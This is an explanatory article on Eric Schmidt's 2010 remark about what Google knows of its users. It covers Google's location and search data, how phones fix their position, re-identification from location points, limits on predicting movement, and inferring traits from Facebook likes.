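# Eric Schmidt's 2010 remark on what Google knows about its users, and the privacy implications of personalisation

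## What Schmidt said in 2010 and what Google could then do

In October 2010 Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, told an audience in Washington that the company knew where its users were, where they had been and, more or less, what they were thinking about. He held the post from August 2001 to April 2011, according to the Economic Club of Washington's *Google's Eric Schmidt Sees Boundless Horizons*. The remark is part of a long argument about personalisation, which means changing what a service shows or says according to data about the individual user.

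A service that personalises has to keep a profile of each user, which is the set of stored facts, predictions or numbers it holds about that person. Part of a profile may come from disclosure, as when a person types a home address into a form or ticks a box marked "gardening". The rest comes from inference, meaning conclusions about the person that the service draws from data. For example, it can put someone who reads gardening sites in the gardening category even if they never ticked the box. People can decide what to disclose, but the service may infer something they never meant to mention, and the inference may be wrong.

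Google had an unusual amount of data to draw on. *Google Agonizes on Privacy as Ad World Vaults Ahead*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Vascellaro, 2010), reported that 943.8 million people used Google's services in June 2010, roughly 75% of everyone online, according to the measurement firm comScore. The company made most of its money from advertising, so it also had a commercial reason to work out what those people wanted.

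### The remark and its wording

Schmidt was speaking at the Washington Ideas Forum, held at the Newseum, NBC Bay Area reported. James Bennet, the editor of The Atlantic, interviewed him for about 25 minutes, much of it on subjects other than privacy. Schmidt complained that lobbyists write America's laws and that the country trains researchers and then denies them visas. Technology came up near the end. According to The New Atlantis, Bennet asked about the possibility of a Google "implant", and Schmidt answered that Google's policy was to go "right up to the creepy line" without crossing it.

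Derek Thompson wrote up the interview for The Atlantic, and by 2 October the technology news site Slashdot had published an excerpt in *'The Laws Are Written By Lobbyists,' Says Google's Schmidt*. The technology blogger John Gruber (2010) quotes Schmidt as beginning, "With your permission you give us more information about you, about your friends", which would let Google improve its searches. Schmidt then said, "We don't need you to type at all." The sentences that made the headlines followed: "We know where you are. We know where you've been." He finished with "We can more or less know what you're thinking about."

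Other copies differ slightly. Daisey (2010), in *Google's CEO*, and HuffPost's *Google's Policy Is To 'Get Right Up To The Creepy Line'* both have "now" for "know" in the last sentence, a slip that probably began on The Atlantic's page. HuffPost also put an ellipsis between the sentence about permission and the sentence about typing, where Thompson had broken the quotation with "he said". Schmidt may therefore have said something in between, so it is unclear whether he meant that Google would know these things about people who agreed to share more, or that it knew them already. Many retellings omit the permission sentence, which removes the ambiguity.

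Some accounts add the line "We can look at bad behavior and modify it." Its source is *We don't need you to type at all*, by Blazecock Pileon (2010), a pseudonymous member of the discussion site MetaFilter who had watched the video and complained that The Atlantic's summary left the line out. The same member called the "bad behavior" very vaguely defined but did not quote the surrounding sentences, so readers can't tell from the post whether Schmidt meant spammers, drivers or everybody. It is quite possible that Thompson's report omitted the line, because it lost detail elsewhere. It has Schmidt saying that an implant "probably" crosses the creepy line, whereas HuffPost, using a transcript by the Washington newspaper The Hill, has him saying firmly that an implant is beyond the line, "at least for the moment, until the technology gets better". Still, one viewer's transcription is weak evidence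 for such a sinister-sounding sentence, and it is safer to leave the sentence out when quoting the remark.

Bennet also asked about "augmented humanity", a phrase Schmidt had used at another conference shortly before. Schmidt replied that some decades ahead computers would be people's assistants, know where their owners were and spare them from having to remember so much. Much of this part of the interview was therefore about the future, but the sentences about location are in the present tense, and a listener had good reason to take them as a description of Google in 2010.

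*How Much Does Google Know About You?* (Ball, 2015) presents the 2010 remark as if Schmidt had made it at a recent Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. It opens with his appearance there and goes straight on to the remark, which was by then more than four years old.

### Schmidt's other statements, and how people took them

Most of the critics already knew of Schmidt's earlier comments on privacy. In December 2009 Maria Bartiromo of the television channel CNBC had asked him whether people should treat Google as their most trusted friend. Boulton (2009) printed the whole answer in *Google and the Schmidt-Schneier Privacy Duel*. Schmidt said that if you are doing something you want nobody to know about, "maybe you shouldn't be doing it in the first place". He added that search engines keep what people type for some time, and that the authorities might obtain it under the Patriot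 Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001.

Security expert Bruce Schneier replied that people who look for a private place to think or talk are not hiding wrongdoing, and that privacy protects them from abuse by those in power. Lauren Weinstein, who ran a long-standing mailing list on privacy, defended Schmidt on this point in PRIVACY Forum's *New Comments by Google's CEO Eric Schmidt Trigger Privacy Concerns* (2010), arguing that in context Schmidt was clearly talking about crimes and other obviously inadvisable acts. The second half of Schmidt's answer supports this defence a little, because it is a useful warning that companies seldom volunteer. But in the first half he said "something that you don't want anyone to know", which covers an illness or a job application as easily as a crime.

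Bartiromo then pointed out that Google held a lot of information about people. "But we don't use it and we don't misuse it," Schmidt said. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Google's own announcements, because the company had begun choosing advertisements based on people's browsing nine months earlier. His argument about misuse was more serious. He said that if Google broke its users' trust, it would lose them to competitors. He made the same case to the Wall Street Journal the next summer, and Ryan Chittum replied in the Columbia Journalism Review. Chittum doubted that somebody with a thousand photographs in Google's Picasa, or ten years of email in Gmail, would find it so easy to leave. Schmidt assumed that users could find out about misuse and were able to leave, and the threat of losing them protects them only if both are true.

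In March 2010, a questioner in Abu Dhabi asked Schmidt who had access to everything Google collected, and whether that scared the audience. "Would you prefer someone else?" Schmidt replied, and asked whether there was a government they would rather put in charge. Fortune (2010) reported laughter and even greater applause. The answer pleased the audience, but it addressed only who should hold the data, and the questioner might have preferred that nobody hold so much.

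At the Techonomy conference at Lake Tahoe in August 2010, Schmidt said that with enough of a person's messages and locations, artificial intelligence could "predict where you are going to go", and that 14 photographs were enough to identify someone. Beavis reported these remarks in *Schmidt*, along with Schmidt's view that governments would demand an end to anonymity online. Weinstein thought the claim about prediction was realistic, "perhaps with a small dose of hyperbole", and objected only to the claim about anonymity, because whistleblowers and political critics depend on being anonymous.

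The other set came from an interview with Holman Jenkins of the Wall Street Journal. Schmidt told him that most people want a search engine "to tell them what they should be doing next" rather than to give them answers. He said that Google knew "roughly who you are, roughly what you care about" and roughly who a person's friends were. Seven weeks later he told Bennet something very similar, qualified by "more or less" instead of "roughly". The claim that Google knew a user's position to within a foot also comes from the Jenkins interview. In the text that Chittum reproduced, those words are outside the quotation marks, so they are Jenkins's summary and may not be what Schmidt said.

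Nicholas Carr, a critic of the internet's effects on thinking, mocked the interview in *Brave New Google* (Carr, 2010), saying he hoped Google would also tell him whom to vote for, since he found that "such a burden". The consultant Stowe Boyd found the prospect chilling. Boulton (2010), in *Google CEO Schmidt Rekindles Privacy Fears with AI Talk*, collected these reactions and disagreed with them. He expected the predictions to arrive inside apps that people already liked, and thought most users would embrace them. The novelist William Gibson (2010), in the New York Times piece *Google's Earth*, wrote that he believed people do want Google to direct them, with "rather complicated qualifiers". Carr and Boyd were objecting to software that decides what comes next, which is a separate complaint from surveillance.

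Commentators therefore already had opinions of Schmidt when the Washington remark appeared. Gruber said Schmidt needed remedial training in "creepy line awareness". The Register's *Google's Schmidt* quoted the remark without the sentence about permission, paired it with his comment that week that it was "a bug that cars were invented before computers", and concluded that human autonomy itself irritated him. NBC Bay Area called the remark creepy but added that Schmidt had said plenty of insightful things the same day.

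Seth Weintraub, who enjoyed Schmidt's candour, gave the best defence of the remark in *Google's CEO has a real PR problem* (Weintraub, 2010). He pointed out that it was true of any company that makes a phone with satellite positioning and also has a search engine. That is a fair account of the mechanics, but it is questionable reassurance because it extends the worry to more companies without reducing it. Weintraub was writing after another slip, when Schmidt was asked on CNN about Street View, Google's street-level photographs, and said that people who disliked pictures of their homes could "just move". Schmidt later said he had misspoken.

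Two MetaFilter readers got closer to the disagreement than most of the journalists did. One said that a phone that can determine its location had greatly improved life, since it could recommend a restaurant in the middle of rural Iowa, and that Schmidt meant no more than this. The other replied that the phone needs its location to do this, but the company does not need to know who is asking. A service could recommend places in a small Iowa town just as well to an anonymous user. On this view, the fact that location is useful does not justify storing it under a person's name.

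Three years later Schmidt, by then chairman, told CNN, "You still know a lot about what you're doing that Google doesn't know," and added that this was fine. The headline of *Schmidt assures* (Mitchell, 2013) turned this into a statement that users know more about themselves than Google does. Schmidt had claimed only that Google didn't know some things, which is compatible with everything he said in 2010. Marc Rotenberg, who headed the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, responded on Facebook by asking whether Schmidt had really said it.

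### What Google held in 2010

The remark contains three claims, about present location, past locations and thoughts, and Google had products that bore on each.

Latitude, a feature of Google Maps, showed users' current locations to friends they had chosen. Google launched it in February 2009, and people had to opt in (Google, 2009). Google also made Android, the operating system on a growing number of phones, and a phone's position already shaped what its owner saw. The claim about current location is easy enough to test by asking how many users Google could locate at a given moment, how precisely, and whether they had turned on a location feature.

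The claim about the past rested on Location History, which Google added to Latitude in November 2009 (Google, 2009). It stored a user's positions, displayed them on a map and let the user delete some or all of them. Chris Lambert, the engineer who announced it, described finding the name of a forgotten barbecue restaurant by looking up where he had stopped on a drive home from Lake Tahoe months before. A companion feature, Location Alerts, told users when friends were nearby and used the stored history to avoid alerting them at home or at work. It took up to a week to learn a person's routine. A year before Schmidt's remark, Google's software was already using recorded positions to infer which places were ordinary for a person. Whether Google knew where somebody had been depended on how complete the record was and how long the company kept it, and Location History held no data on anyone who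 never enabled it.

Users' thoughts are harder to know, and the obvious source was the search log. Google stored searches with the network address of the user's computer and made them anonymous after 18 months, as Vascellaro reported. An internal Google paper of 2008 described the search database as "the BEST source of user interests found on the Internet". People type things into a search box that they would not tell a friend, so a company with the log can know a good deal about what is on their minds without inferring anything.

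From December 2009 Google personalised search results for everyone who had not opted out, including people without an account. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results*, the system recorded which results a person clicked on. If somebody kept choosing Amazon, it moved Amazon up the list in later searches where Amazon was relevant. Google kept this history for signed-in users until they deleted it. For everyone else, it kept the history for 180 days and linked it to the browser through a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a returning visitor. Signed-out users could not look at their histories.

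Advertising used a different store of data. Until March 2009 Google chose advertisements mainly by what a person was searching for or reading at that moment. It then began to attach interest categories to each browser according to the sites its user visited. Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009) openly distinguished inference from disclosure. The system could infer a taste for adventure travel from somebody's browsing, or the person could pick the category from a list. Users could inspect, edit or delete their categories on a settings page. By the summer of 2010 the system was tracking browsers across more than a million websites, by Vascellaro's account, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had shouted at each other in a meeting over how far to take it.

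Google also held users' Gmail messages, which in August 2010 it kept apart from its other data. Software scanned the messages to place advertisements beside them, but Google did not use their contents to target advertisements on other sites. Vascellaro's example was Ari Brand, a 26-year-old actor in Manhattan. Google had the 23,000 emails he had sent, his searches, and a household budget showing that he had paid $733 for a television, all in what Vascellaro called "separate pots". Schmidt's "we know" does not reflect this separation, because Google as a company had all these facts about Brand but no single profile contained them all.

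The newest product was Google Instant, launched on 8 September 2010, about three weeks before the forum. It guessed the rest of a query from the first letters and displayed results for the guess. Google's announcement, *Search* (2010), called this "search-before-you-type" and put the saving at two to five seconds per search. *Google Instant* (Copeland, 2010) quotes Google engineer Othar Hansson as telling reporters, "It's not quite psychic but it is very clever." Schmidt's line about not needing to type sounds like an extension of the product, though he had told Jenkins in August that he wanted to go further, to searches that ran on a user's behalf without any typing.

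The claim about thoughts cannot be tested if taken literally. A testable version is that Google could use what it held about a person to predict that person's interests or next search better than someone who knew only what people in general search for. Instant's best-known feature does not meet that standard. In Copeland's example, a user types "w" and gets the local weather, but "weather" is a sensible guess for almost anybody, and only the choice of town depends on the user. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, had a better example. He searched for "spain" and then for "travel", and Google told him that it had altered the second set of results based on his history, almost certainly by adding Spain. Google had inferred his intentions, probably correctly, but it had used only his previous query. Sullivan asked Google what proportion of searches it personalised and how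 much of a page it changed, but the company would not give him any figures.

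## How phones record where people are, and what a location record reveals

Schmidt's claims about where people are and have been are easier to check than his claim about their thoughts, because a recorded position is a measurement whose error can be estimated. A phone works out its position from several kinds of radio signal. Some can place it in a particular building and others only in a city, so how much a company knows about where someone is depends on which signals it receives and how often.

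### How a phone finds its position

The most precise signal outdoors is usually GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal left it. The phone compares that time with the time of arrival and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. With a perfect clock, three distances would be enough to fix its position. Phone clocks are not that good, and an error of one millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. The phone therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses at least four satellites. For each satellite *i* it has the equation

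ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the phone's position in three dimensions, c the speed of light and b the clock error. Four such equations give x and b together. Under an open sky, a smartphone typically gets within 4.9 metres of its true position. Near buildings, bridges and trees the error grows, and indoors there may be no usable signal at all.

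Wi-Fi covers much of that gap. A router broadcasts an identifying number to every device in range, including devices that never connect to it. A company with a map of routers can work out a phone's location from the combination of routers it detects. Google gets its map from Android phones. According to Google's page on location data, phones with the relevant setting turned on periodically send their GPS position and details of nearby routers and cell towers, under a temporary identifier that Google does not associate with any person. A phone passing a house can therefore help locate a different phone inside it.

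In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) report the location error of phones in ordinary use by students at the Technical University of Denmark. The phones took each position from GPS or Wi-Fi, whichever was better at the time. The median error was about 20 metres, and more than 90% of readings had an error below 40 metres. These figures are the phones' own estimates, so they could be somewhat optimistic.

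Bluetooth positioning works like Wi-Fi positioning, but over a shorter distance. Shops and stations install beacons, which are small transmitters that broadcast an identifier, and a phone that detects one is probably within a few tens of metres of it. The location estimate depends on an accurate record of where the beacon was installed.

A phone also has to stay in contact with a cell tower to receive calls, so the phone company knows roughly where every customer is. The error depends on how far apart the towers are. The US Supreme Court's ruling on police use of Google's location data, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), cites an earlier case in which the records placed a man in sectors ranging from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Circles with those areas would have radii of about 320 metres and 1.8 kilometres.

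The least precise source of location is the IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a connection. Every website needs it to send anything back, so a user cannot switch it off like GPS. Providers assign addresses roughly by region, and Google describes the result only as a "general area". The estimate can be wrong by hundreds of kilometres if the person uses a VPN, which relays traffic through a computer somewhere else.

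Android combines these signals with readings from the phone's motion sensors and its barometer. Air pressure falls slightly with every storey, so a phone can use it to estimate its height in a building.

### What Location History recorded

The *Chatrie* opinion also describes in detail how Location History worked in 2019, ten years after Google added it to Latitude. By the Court's account, over 500 million people have turned it on. It used all the signals above to place a phone within about 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. It recorded the phone's location about every two minutes, or about 720 times a day.

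A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres, while the smallest sector in the earlier case covered about 324,000. Location History could therefore place a person in an area at least 250 times smaller than the phone company could. It also recorded locations seven times as often as the phone company, which had logged its customer 101 times a day on average.

Both of the Court's figures need some qualification. Accuracy varied from place to place, and Google attached an error estimate to each reading. Frequency also varies, at least now. According to Google's page on location data, a phone may record its location several times a minute when somebody is navigating with Google Maps, but only once every few hours when it is idle. A sleeping person's phone may therefore record far fewer than 30 readings an hour, although nearly all the missing readings would have shown the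 same place.

Once a user had turned the service on, it ran in the background whether or not they were using the phone. It kept running even if they deleted the app they had used to turn it on. Users saw the record on a map called Timeline, and Google (2026) compared the record to a diary in its brief to the Court.

The service was off by default, though Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on. The American government told the Court that only about a third of account holders had done so. The Court thought this share was probably too low, because the total number of account holders seemed to include millions of people in countries such as China, where collecting the data is illegal. Even so, "We know where you've been" was never true of all Google's users at this level of detail. For those who had turned the service on, Schmidt's remark became much more accurate after 2010.

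### From points to places

A list of 720 coordinates means little until software turns it into places. Cuttone and colleagues published a simple procedure for this, covering the first two of the four steps below.

1. *Find the stays.* The software goes through the readings in order of time. While each position is less than 50 metres from the one before, it assigns them to the same stop, and a larger jump ends the stop. It then discards any stop of 15 minutes or less. The Danish phones took a reading every 15 minutes, but the method also suits two-minute readings, since a person walking normally covers about 160 metres in that time. A car in a traffic jam might not, and the minimum duration removes most of those cases.
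2. *Group the stays into places.* Monday's position at the office will differ by a few metres from Tuesday's. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN joins stops that lie within 50 metres of one another, which makes each place about the size of a large building.
3. *Label home and work.* The place where a phone spends most nights is probably its owner's home, and the place where it spends most weekday mornings and afternoons is probably their workplace. The rule goes wrong for night nurses, and it would struggle with people like Cuttone's students, who had no single workplace and moved between classes.
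4. *Match the other stays to a map.* The software looks up which businesses or institutions occupy the coordinates. If there are several candidates, it can compare their opening hours with the time and length of the visit.

Here is how this might work for one invented weekday, with a reading every two minutes.

| Time | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00–07:40 | 230 | Stay at A (home) |
| 07:40–08:20 | 20 | Travel |
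| 08:20–12:10 | 115 | Stay at B (work) |
| 12:10–12:20 | 5 | Travel |
| 12:20–13:00 | 20 | Stay at C (a clinic on the map) |
| 13:00–13:10 | 5 | Travel |
| 13:10–17:30 | 130 | Stay at B (work) |
| 17:30–18:10 | 20 | Travel |
| 18:10–18:50 | 20 | Stay at D (a mosque on the map) |
| 18:50–19:00 | 5 | Travel |
| 19:00–24:00 | 150 | Stay at A (home) |

The software has reduced 720 readings to six stays at four places. It would need a few weeks of data to label A and B with any confidence, but it could label C and D with only a map. The clinic visit accounts for less than 3% of the day's readings and is probably the part that the phone's owner would least like to share.

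A location error of 20 metres could place the phone in the clinic when its owner was in the pharmacy next door. The length of the stay helps tell the two apart, because few people wait 40 minutes for a prescription. Height also helps, as in the Court's example of a building with a doctor's office on the first floor and a private apartment on the tenth.

A location record is weaker evidence of why someone made a visit than of the visit itself. The government argued in *Chatrie* that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why somebody went there. That is true, since the person may have been driving a parent to an appointment or repairing a printer. The Court answered that people reasonably regard some trips as private anyway, and quoted an earlier opinion that lists visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer. A visit to a specialised clinic has fewer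 possible explanations than a visit to a general one. Repeated visits narrow them further, because 40 minutes every Thursday for three months looks like treatment and eight hours every weekday looks like a job.

Inferring someone's religion from a single visit to a mosque can lead to the same kind of mistake, since one visit is much weaker evidence than weekly visits. Google's brief describes a police demand that covered more than a thousand people who attended funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Metxico. A rule that infers religion from one stay at a place of worship would have labelled all of them Muslim, including any colleagues and neighbours who had come to pay their respects.

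Even a short record can be revealing. In the *Chatrie* investigation, police obtained two hours of movements for nine people whose phones had been near a robbed credit union. The data included trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

### How few points single out one person

Companies often remove names from location records before sharing or publishing them. This gives people limited protection, because hardly anyone goes to all the same places at the same times as another person.

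In a 2013 study reported in Live Science's *Think You're Anonymous?*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how easily location records can single out one person. They used 15 months of phone company data, without names, on 1.5 million people in a European country. They picked a few of a person's recorded places and times at random and counted how many other people in the data matched all of them. Four points matched no one else about 95% of the time. Because the data came from phone companies, the locations were much coarser than those in Location History.

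A newer test used a public file of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) describes how researchers worked out the real city and dates behind the file and then repeated the matching exercise. One random point was enough to single out about 13% of people, two points about 97%, and three nearly everyone. The second point makes such a difference because hundreds of people may be at the same station at half past eight, but very few of them will also be at the same swimming pool on Saturday afternoon.

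A few location points are enough to single out most people even in a file that covers a whole country, not just in one of 100,000 or 1.5 million people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* calculates a minimum for the share of people who would be unique in a file of 20 million. That share falls more and more slowly as the file grows, so its curve never dips below a straight line drawn along its slope at any point. The researchers measured the slope between 900,000 and one million people and extended the line to 20 million. At that size, at least 73% of people would still be unique from four points and at least 90% from five. The calculation assumes that people move independently of each other, which is not quite true of couples or school classes, but it would take a great many such groups to change the conclusion.

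To attach a name to a unique record, an attacker needs outside knowledge that matches it, such as a home address or a dated photograph. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes work in which researchers tried to link records in practice and found large mismatches of place and time, which earlier studies had underestimated. Attacks designed to tolerate these mismatches improved re-identification by 17%.

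Home and work are especially useful to an attacker because they are easy to extract from the record and look up elsewhere. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study in which the two most-visited towers, probably those nearest home and work, could have identified up to 35% of a network's users. This is much lower than 95%, but the attacker needs only two facts, both of which a person's employer and neighbours already know. The 2018 survey also mentions a researcher who searched Google and Facebook for the drop-off addresses of people who often spent their nights at a particular club, and identified some of the people with high probability.

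### How predictable people's movements are

At the Techonomy conference, Schmidt said that software could predict where a person was going to go. *Limits of Predictability* (Song et al., 2010), published in *Science* six months earlier, seemed to support him. It estimated that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's location 93% of the time.

The researchers used three months of billing records from a mobile phone company, which had logged the nearest tower whenever a customer used the phone. Each tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average. From about 10 million customers, they chose 50,000 who used their phones at least once every two hours on average, then dropped the 5,000 with the sparsest records. Even then, a typical person's location was missing for about 70% of hours. The researchers therefore estimated what complete records would look like, and checked the method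 on 100 people whose location they had for every hour.

They then treated each person's movements as an hourly sequence of towers and calculated its entropy, which measures how much new information, in bits, each entry adds to the earlier ones. Somebody who moved at random among 64 towers would have an entropy of 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. The typical person's entropy was 0.8 bits once the researchers accounted for the order of visits and the time spent at each tower. The person's next location was therefore as uncertain as a random choice among 2^0.8, or about 1.74, places.

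A result from information theory, Fano's inequality, turns entropy into a limit on prediction. If a person has entropy S and visits N places, no algorithm can be right more often than Π, where

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

and H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π).

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess will be right. The remaining term covers wrong guesses, when the person must be at one of the other N − 1 places. The formula treats those places as equally likely, which is most favourable to the predictor for a given S.

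Suppose that S = 0.8 bits and N = 50, so log₂ 49 is about 5.61. There is no neat way to solve for Π, but trial and error works well. With Π = 0.926, H(Π) is about 0.38 and the other term is 0.074 × 5.61, or about 0.42. These add up to 0.80, so the limit is about 92.6%. Raising N to 64 only raises the limit to 92.8%, so it depends much more on how regular a person is than on how many places they visit.

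The 93% is an upper limit on predictive accuracy, not the accuracy of any actual program. Song and colleagues also tested a simple rule that guesses the tower where the person has most often been at that hour of the week. It was right about 70% of the time, rising to about 90% at night and falling around lunchtime and in the early evening. To their surprise, people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were just as predictable as those who stayed within ten.

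Later researchers asked what the 93% measured. A program that predicts somebody will be in the same place in an hour will usually be right. Cuttone and colleagues separated this kind of prediction from the harder problem of predicting where a person will go when they next move. They had between three months and a year of data on each of 454 students. For predictions of the next 15 minutes, in squares 50 metres wide, the theoretical limit on accuracy was about 95%. A standard model called a Markov chain, which predicts the next position from the current one, reached about 70%, as did always predicting that the student would stay put. The two methods' scores for individual students were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.993, so the model had captured little more than people's tendency to stay where they are.

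In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) repeated the test with 604 people from the same Danish project, at roughly the scale Song had used. Predicting that a person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time, and the theoretical limit was 95.5%, so almost all of the apparent predictability came from people not moving.

| Study | What the program predicts | Theoretical limit | Simple method |
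|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Tower in the next hour | 93% | 70% (usual tower at that hour) |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Position in the next hour, 1.7 km squares | 95.5% | 88.3% (stays put) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Position in the next 15 minutes, 50 m squares | 95% | 70% (stays put) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Next place visited | 68% | 40% (Markov chain) |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Next place visited | 71.1% | 39.8% (Markov chain) |

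The two groups agree closely on predicting a person's next place, although Ikanovic and Mollgaard used a clustering distance of 5 metres and Cuttone's group used 50. Their agreement is less convincing because the data came from the same students. These students also probably have less regular lives than office workers.

People's movements are hard to predict mainly because they keep going to new places. Between 20% and 25% of the students' moves were to somewhere they had not been during the study, and about 70% of all the places they visited appeared only once in the data. They discovered about four new places a week, and the rate did not fall over the year. A program that chooses from a list of known places will be wrong every time someone goes somewhere new. Cuttone's group also tried to predict when a student was about to do so. Their best model identified 65% of these moves, but 70%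 of its predictions of a new place were wrong.

Recent work has not settled the disagreement. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that predictability remains around 90% even at the scale of individual buildings. That figure comes from a study of how the limit varies with the size of the area and the time interval, so the objection about staying put probably applies to it too. The review also acknowledges that people who explore more are harder to predict.

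Schmidt was therefore right in a limited sense. With a few months of records, a company can predict with some confidence that a person will be at home at three in the morning, or that somebody who is at work at eleven will still be there at a quarter past. It is much worse at predicting where a person will go next, which is the question most people would have in mind. Better models could improve on the 40%, but accuracy is limited to about 70% for any program that uses only the sequence of places, without other data such as a calendar or a flight confirmation. Cuttone and colleagues suggested that accurate prediction might need email, calendars and social media as well, and Google already had the first two for many of its users.

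### Google's move of the record to users' phones

Google kept Location History, now called Timeline, on its servers for most of its existence. In December 2023 it announced that it would move the records to users' devices, and it completed the change in July 2025, having transferred or deleted all the records stored on its servers. Google told the Supreme Court in its brief that it can no longer search the data and so cannot answer police demands for a list of phones that were near a crime.

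When Google kept location records in a central store, it could look up which of its hundreds of millions of users had been at a given clinic on a given day. That search is impossible now that the records are on separate phones. Nobody can view Timeline on the web any more, either. Google's help page describes an optional backup, which puts an encrypted copy on the company's servers so that users can restore their history if they lose their phone. Google's statement to the Court implies that it cannot read these copies, although the help page gives no details of the encryption.

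The user's record still exists, and someone who can unlock the phone may be able to see it. Deleting an entry has also become less reliable. Google warns that edits and deletions on one device do not carry over to others, so a person who deletes a clinic visit from their phone may still have it on a tablet they were carrying at the time.

Google still uses Timeline for advertising. Its page on location data says that, depending on a user's settings, the company may combine Timeline data with records of the ads the user has interacted with to estimate how often ads lead to shop visits. Google could do this while Timeline data stays on the phone if the phone works out the visit and sends Google only a result, but the page does not explain how this works.

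Turning Timeline off does not stop Google from saving location in other ways. If a signed-in user searches for the weather with their search history turned on, Google stores the general area of the search with the query. The area is at least 3 square kilometres, expanded if necessary to cover the locations of at least 1,000 people, and Google deletes it after 30 days. Google can also estimate an area from the IP address, and it removes part of that address from its advertising logs after nine months. It keeps the home and work addresses that people save in their accounts until they delete them, and may use those for advertising too. For these users, Google does not need to infer home and work, the two most identifying places, from nightly readings.

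Three square kilometres is also the average area covered by a tower in the data behind the 93% figure. Even positions this coarse can reveal a person's routine if there are enough of them. The 30-day limit is therefore an important protection, and so is Google's practice of saving an area only when somebody uses one of its services, rather than every two minutes.

The Record pointed out in March 2026 that other technology companies had not changed their practices when Google did. The Supreme Court's opinion mentions fitness apps that trace running routes and ride-hailing apps that often track customers even when the apps are not in use. Police have sent the same kind of demand to Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, though Google was the only company known to respond. Phone companies still log the towers that their customers' phones connect to, and customers can stop this only by disconnecting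 their phones from the network.

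## How searches, clicks and likes are used to predict interests and traits

A company that knows where people go still has to infer what they care about, but people often tell a search engine their interests through their searches. In early August 2006, AOL, a large American internet company, publicly posted about 20 million of its users' searches online for researchers. According to Schneier's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, the release covered roughly 658,000 users over three months and made up about a third of 1% of AOL's data for that period. That is an average of only about 30 searches per person, or one every three days.

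AOL had removed usernames and network addresses, but it gave each user a number so that researchers could follow one person's searches over time. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a subdivision in the same county, and for several people with the surname Arnold. From these clues, two New York Times reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow who lived in Lilburn. "Those are my searches," she told the reporters when they read some of them to her, according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*. The same number also linked her to more private searches, including "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything". AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it.

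Anyone who opened the file could also see that user 3505202 had asked about depression and medical leave, and that user 7268042 had typed "fear that spouse contemplating cheating". But a search log doesn't show why people searched for something. User 17556639, who searched for "how to kill your wife" and then for pictures of dead people and car crashes, could have been planning a murder or writing a thriller. Similarly, someone who searches for numb fingers may be asking about a friend's symptoms.

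### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

Most of what people do online is less explicit than a search, so a company has to infer more from it. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) measured how much a company could infer from Facebook likes, which users give to pages, photos and friends' posts. The data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality. They shared their likes and profiles, and many also took psychological tests.

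The researchers first made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 likes. A cell contained 1 if the user had liked the item and 0 otherwise. The average user had 170 likes, so about 10 million of the table's 3.26 billion cells, or 0.3%, contained a 1. A table like this is hard to use directly because so few cells contain a 1, and because a regression with almost as many columns as people will fit many patterns that are due only to chance.

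They therefore shrank it with a technique called singular value decomposition, which approximates the table M as a product of three smaller ones:

M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

U has 100 numbers for each user, V has 100 numbers for each like, and Σ has a weight for each of the 100 components. A component is a pattern of likes that tend to occur together. The first component accounts for as much of the variation in the table as any single pattern can, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. One component might be high for fans of country music and low for fans of rap. Two country fans would then get similar scores on that component even if they had liked entirely different singers. Recommender systems use the same kind of reduction to rank items.

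The last step was an ordinary regression on each user's scores, C₁ to C₁₀₀. For a number such as age, it was

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

and the computer chose α and the βs to fit people whose age it had. For a trait with two possible values, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of sum, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of −2 gives about 12%. For sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, the researchers used only 30 components because they had this information for fewer people. They tested every regression by fitting it to nine tenths of the people and using it to predict the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predictions for every tenth.

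| Groups to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Gay and heterosexual women | 0.75 |
| Users whose parents separated before they were 21, and others | 0.60 |

Few of these predictions came from obvious clues. Under 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signals such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". People therefore can't keep their sexuality private just by avoiding revealing pages. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason.

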